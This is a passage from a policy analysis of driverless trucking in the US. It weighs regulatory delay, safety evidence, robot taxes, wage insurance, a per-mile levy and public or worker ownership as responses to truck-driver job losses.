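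The bill has stalled. The old funding law expired in September, and Congress extended the programmes only to 11 December, according to APTA's *Congress Passes Continuing Resolution and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension Act* (2026). Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, noted in early November that the full House had never voted on the bill and was unlikely to before the new Congress. Supporters were still urging its passage in late November. If it fails, Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, wants to start from the same text in 2027. The Department would then have two years to write the safety standard, so national rules are unlikely before 2029.

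### What delay costs and protects

Suppose a rule preserves one long-haul job for another year. The driver covers 100,000 miles and avoids a pay cut of $12,760, the gap between heavy-truck and light-truck pay. If a driving system would have cost 50 cents a mile to run and the driver costs $1.03, the delay costs everyone else 53 cents a mile, or a total of $53,000. If the driver costs 77 cents, the total is $27,000. Delay therefore costs others roughly two to four dollars for each dollar it saves the driver.

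If the aim is only to protect income, it would be cheaper to pay the driver the $12,760. But nobody is offering to pay it, and drivers have good reason to prefer a rule that works now to compensation that may never come.

Delay can also reduce the number of drivers who are laid off. If 5% of established drivers leave each year, about 23% will have left after five years. But this reduces layoffs only if carriers hire fewer new drivers in the meantime. If they replace everyone who leaves, the same number of drivers will be laid off five years later.

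Shippers' losses from delay would start small and grow. *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation* (Herger, 2026), a blog post critical of the lawsuit, cites a forecast, apparently from Aurora's consultants, that US consumers will save $9 billion a year by 2035. California's share of those savings, based on population, would be about $1 billion.

A rule in one state also protects only the drivers on that state's roads. California's ban lasted about a decade, and developers built their trucks in Texas instead.

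### Is delay safer?

Crashes involving large trucks killed 5,472 people in the United States in 2023, or roughly 1.7 for every 100 million miles that trucks drove. A federal study of serious truck crashes in the early 2000s traced the critical error or failure to the truck in 55% of cases, and to the truck's driver in 87% of those. A perfect driving system might therefore prevent about half of such crashes, and could prevent somewhat more if it also avoided crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

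The best evidence that software can drive more safely than people comes from robotaxis. Waymo's own researchers (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. AVIA, the developers' trade association, says its members have driven more than 360 million autonomous miles on US roads.

The Teamsters reply that a loaded truck can weigh 16 times as much as a robotaxi and moves at highway speed. They are right that the robotaxi record doesn't settle whether driverless trucks are safe. A car on a city street can usually stop within a few car lengths, while a truck at 65 miles an hour needs more than the length of a football field. Driverless trucks have also covered far too few miles for anyone to establish their fatal crash rate.

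In the consultants' scenario for 2035, driverless trucks would cover 33 billion miles a year. At the current average death rate, that distance would involve about 550 deaths. Trucks that were twice as safe would save about 275 lives a year, and trucks that were 20% more dangerous would cause about 110 more deaths. (Both figures are probably too high because highways are safer than other roads.) The possible gain or loss of life is a good argument for a staged permit like California's, which collects evidence while few trucks are running. Once that evidence exists, the safety stakes are only a weak argument for still requiring a human aboard.

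Critics, including the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, say that the union is using safety as a cover for protecting jobs. The institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit, but says that the suit doesn't ask for the missing study. That seems wrong, because Riquelmy reports that the union wants the judge to declare the regulations "major", which would make the study compulsory. A union can care about both jobs and safety, and its motive doesn't affect whether the DMV followed the law.

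### How US taxes treat a driver and a machine

Taxes can encourage a carrier to replace a driver even when keeping the driver would cost the economy less. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, but equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. The rates differ mainly because wages are subject to payroll tax as well as income tax, and because firms can deduct the cost of equipment much faster than it wears out. In 2025 Congress permanently allowed businesses to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year.

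Suppose a driver costs a carrier $100 and keeps $70 after tax, while a system that does the same work costs $90, almost none of it tax. The carrier saves $10 by switching. If the driver then stops working because no other job pays enough to be worth taking, the switch has used nearly $90 of resources to replace work the driver would have done for $70. If the driver moves to another job that pays as much, this loss disappears, because the wages from the new job are taxed too.

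In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, nearly the reverse of the actual ones. Adopting them would raise employment by 4% and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. If Congress left the existing rates alone, the next-best option would be an additional tax of about 10% on automated tasks. Equipment owners would pay for such a reform at first, but some of the cost would later reach workers and consumers because firms would invest less.

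*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence against this view. It examines an earlier version of the faster deductions in US manufacturing and finds that plants that benefited more bought more equipment but also hired more workers. This suggests that most equipment helps workers do their jobs, so a higher tax on all of it could hurt them. The finding is weaker evidence about equipment designed to replace workers, which is why a tax aimed only at automation has some appeal.

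For trucks, payroll tax matters far more than fast deductions. It takes 15.3% of wages, split equally between employer and employee, or 12.5 cents a mile on ATRI's average driver wage. Deducting a $200,000 truck at once instead of over the normal four tax years is worth about $2,900 at a discount rate of 8%, or half a cent a mile over the truck's life. New heavy trucks are also subject to a 12% federal excise tax. It applies to accessories sold with the truck, so it would probably cover sensors and computers.

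### How high should a robot tax be?

Economists usually advise against taxing machines, because such a tax makes production less efficient without necessarily helping anyone. They recommend letting output grow and redistributing through the income tax instead. Two papers work out when that advice fails.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, consider an economy where automation lowers the pay of people in routine jobs. The government can see what people earn but not what kind of worker they are. If it taxes high earners heavily to help routine workers, some skilled people will work less. A robot tax narrows the pay gap directly, so the government can tax high earners less heavily. The optimal robot tax is about 5% in the first decade, about 2% in the second and below 1% in the third. It then drops to zero because the older routine workers have retired and younger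 people have chosen other careers.

Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive a formula for the optimal tax on robots. It depends mostly on how robots affect wages at each level of the pay scale and how much a higher price reduces firms' robot purchases, both of which economists can measure. With estimates for factory robots in the United States, the optimal tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Some tax is justified because robots widened inequality, but a high tax would deter firms from buying many useful robots while changing wages only a little. The optimal rate may fall as automation spreads.

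Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, offer another reason to slow automation. Displaced workers often can't borrow to get through years of lower pay, and firms ignore that hardship when they decide how fast to automate. Slowing automation can then make the economy more efficient, even if the government doesn't care about inequality.

No country has taxed robots heavily enough to test these results. South Korea's 2017 tax change, often called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for automation.

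None of these models is about trucks, but their rates can be applied to a driverless truck. The table assumes that the truck's sensors and computers cost $150,000 and last a million miles, and that Aurora charges its lowest fee, 85 cents a mile.

| Rate | Source | Tax on the equipment, cents per mile | Tax on the fee, cents per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Costinot and Werning, low | 0.15 | 0.9 |
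| 3.7% | Costinot and Werning, high | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| About 5% | Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, first decade | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| About 10% | Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo | 1.5 | 8.5 |

Most of a driverless truck's value is in the software, so a tax on the equipment would leave most of that value untaxed. A tax on the supplier's fee raises nearly six times as much. Even at 10%, this tax is well below the 22 cents a mile that a carrier saves on a door-to-door trip, so it would not stop such trips from becoming driverless. It could stop marginal trips, such as a 1,000-mile trip with local drivers at both ends, where the saving is only 2 cents a mile. A 3.7% tax would eliminate that saving if the supplier passed it on. A small robot tax would therefore prevent only so-so automation, the kind that does workers least good.

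However, the fee is awkward to tax. It pays for engineers and remote assistants as well as profit, so part of the tax would fall on labour. A supplier could also avoid the tax by charging less per mile and more for the truck, or by hauling the freight itself, as Aurora does now, and so charging no fee.

A tax on profit would avoid these problems and would hardly slow adoption. But developers have made large losses so far, and US law lets companies use past losses to offset up to 80% of each later year's taxable profit. Shareholders also owe no tax on a rise in the value of their shares until they sell, though founders could already borrow against theirs. The government might therefore wait a decade or more for the revenue.

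### Wage insurance, retraining and early retirement

Compensation lets the trucks run and pays the people who lose. Taxpayers fund it unless the government charges the industry.

Wage insurance covers part of the gap between a displaced worker's old and new pay, so it starts only when the person takes a new job. A US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 and over half of the gap, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. It raised total earnings over four years by about $18,000, or 26%, mostly because people went back to work sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive calculate that the programme paid for itself through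 extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits.

An earlier Canadian experiment found a much smaller effect. In the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of the gap between their old and new earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within six months. The offer raised the proportion who found such work in time by only about four percentage points. The US result is more recent and covers older workers, who are more like truckers, but wage insurance may not always pay for itself.

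For a driver who moves to a delivery van, half the pay gap is $6,380 a year. The driver would reach the $10,000 limit within two years, having recovered about 5% of the $198,000 lifetime loss estimated earlier. Paying half the gap until retirement at 65 would be worth about $87,000. Congress let the trade programme lapse in 2022, and it never covered workers displaced by machines.

Wage insurance for a few thousand former truckers a year can hardly lower local wages in a labour market of 160 million people, except perhaps in a town that depends on trucking. The usual objection is that it subsidises bad jobs, because an employer can offer less when the government makes up part of the difference. This would be a serious problem if most applicants had the subsidy.

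Retraining gets more political support than its record justifies. A large randomised study of the main federal job programme (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) found that access to funded training didn't raise earnings within 30 months. Longer courses can do better. Hyman (2018) found that trade-displaced workers who qualified for training and other help earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't qualify, though the yearly advantage had faded by the end. Programmes that train people for particular local employers have the best results, raising earnings by 12% to 34% in trials reviewed by Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022). But they screen applicants carefully and mostly serve low-paid workers, so a 55-year-old trucker may gain much less.

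The BUILD Act would authorise $27.5 million for training drivers and technicians in fiscal 2027. That is about $94 for each of the 294,000 drivers in Viscelli's estimate. Drivers would receive less than that, because some of the money would go to mechanics and technicians who have lost nothing.

Early retirement suits drivers who are too old to retrain, and it helped the longshoremen's workforce shrink without layoffs. Paying a driver half of average trucker pay from age 60 to 65 would cost about $137,000 at a 4% discount rate. But early retirement pays people to stop doing useful work, and leaving early may harm their health. When Austria let workers over 50 in certain regions draw unemployment benefits for four years, Kuhn and colleagues found that men who left work early as a result were more likely to die before their late sixties. Letting drivers choose between a pension and wage insurance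 would avoid pushing anyone out of work.

### A levy on driverless miles

A fixed charge per driverless mile would be harder to avoid than a tax on the fee. Interstate carriers already report their miles in each state for fuel tax, and California's new rules require developers to report the miles their vehicles drive. At 225,000 miles a year, one cent a mile comes to $2,250 per truck.

| Driverless miles a year | What would produce them | Raised by one cent a mile |
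|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Aurora's target of 200 trucks | $450,000 |
| 129 million | The 575 trucks planned by Hirschbach and DTL | $1.3 million |
| 33 billion | The consultants' scenario for 2035 | $330 million |
| 42.5 billion | All long-haul miles | $425 million |

To replace a driver's whole loss of pay, the levy would have to be

levy per mile = yearly pay gap ÷ miles the driver used to cover

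which is $12,760/100,000, or about 13 cents. That would take more than half of the carrier's 22-cent saving. If half of the drivers would have left anyway, about 6 cents is enough. The government also loses around 2 cents a mile in payroll tax when a driver moves to a lower-paid job, so a one-cent levy would not even cover that.

One cent a mile could fund a more modest aim, such as wage insurance for laid-off workers. On the fastest path in the Department of Transportation's model, layoffs peak at almost 10,000 a year. Insurance at $10,000 per worker would cost about $100 million that year. One cent a mile would raise that sum from 10 billion miles, which is what about 44,000 trucks would drive in a year.

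Who pays the levy depends on how much suppliers compete. A single supplier that prices its system just below the cost of a driver can't add the levy to its fee, because carriers would go back to hiring drivers, so it has to pay out of its own margin. If many suppliers already charge no more than their costs, they must pass the levy on, and shippers and eventually households pay it. The levy therefore falls on owners exactly when they are keeping most of the drivers' lost pay.

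Since 2018 the Australian state of New South Wales has charged about a dollar on every taxi and ride-hail trip to compensate the taxi industry for competition from Uber. Most of the money went to owners of taxi licences, which had lost much of their value, and not to drivers who rented their cabs. Most of the money from a trucking levy could also go to owners if owner-operators claimed for the fall in the value of their trucks and employees had no one to claim for them.

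Drivers who expect compensation have less reason to fight the technology in court, and on the earlier figures a year's delay costs several times what the drivers stand to lose. That is a practical answer to the fair question of why truckers should receive help that typists and telephone operators never got. One could also answer that those workers should have had it too.

### Spreading the ownership

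The remaining approach is to give more people a claim on the profits. Public funds do this collectively. Alaska has invested part of its oil income since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the payments had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time.

Several national proposals follow the same idea. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a US sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The 2025 tax law created "Trump Accounts", which put $1,000 of public money into US share funds for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 4% a year after inflation, that grows to about $2,000 by age 18, but today's drivers are too old to receive the deposit.

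How a public fund gets its shares matters more than how many it holds. If it buys them at the market price, taxpayers put up the money and existing owners give up nothing, because the price already includes the profits investors expect. The fund gets part of the windfall only if companies give it shares for free or it buys them before the price rises.

Even a free stake would pay out little. A tenth of Aurora is worth $1.5 billion at $7.50 a share. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year would distribute $60 million, or 18 cents per US resident. If the money went only to the 294,000 exposed drivers, each would get about $204 a year.

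Worker shares would make employees part-owners of their companies. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff published a report on AI and jobs that called for large companies to give workers at least 20% of their shares, along with a robot tax and a 32-hour week. The report's estimate that AI could replace 47% of truckers within ten years is poor evidence because it came from asking ChatGPT. O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016) reviewed 102 samples of firms and found that those with employee ownership tended to perform slightly better, so such schemes need not hurt productivity.

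Giving employees shares would suit trucking poorly because the drivers and the gains are in different companies. At Aurora, the shares would go to engineers who already have plenty. Drivers would get shares in the carriers they work for, but competition will probably force carriers to pass on most of their savings to customers. Congress could require suppliers to give shares to displaced drivers, but all of Aurora was worth only $15 billion. If just 100,000 drivers lost $198,000 each, their losses would come to almost $20 billion.

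A basic income would give everyone a regular payment, regardless of what they had lost. In the largest recent US trial, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. The response was modest for a payment of $12,000 a year. Those who received the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower.

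The objection to a basic income is its cost. The same payment to every US adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, while the wages exposed to highway automation total about $18 billion, or $53 per resident. Supporters can fairly reply that they are concerned with AI's effect on the whole economy, not on trucking alone. If many occupations shrink at once, it becomes hard to decide who lost a job to a machine, and a universal payment removes the need to decide.

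### How the policies compare

| Policy | Slows adoption | Reaches the drivers who lose | Reaches the owners who gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: a person aboard | Almost stops it | Yes, while the rule lasts | Prevents the gain instead of sharing it |
| Taxes: 1% to 5% of the fee | Only on marginal trips | Only if the money is set aside for them | Yes, if suppliers face little competition |
| Compensation, funded by a levy | A little | Yes, though it covers only part of a large loss | Same as the tax |
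| Wider ownership | Hardly | Very little | Only if owners give up shares for free |

A levy that pays for wage insurance is the cheapest way to reach both the drivers and the owners, but the money would arrive late. The first few thousand drivers could lose their jobs while driverless trucks cover well under a billion miles a year. At that mileage, a levy of one cent a mile would raise less than $10 million a year. The government would have to lend the fund money at the start or charge more per mile in the early years. Charging more early makes some sense because suppliers and the first carriers keep most of the saving then, but suppliers would still be losing money and would lobby hard against it.
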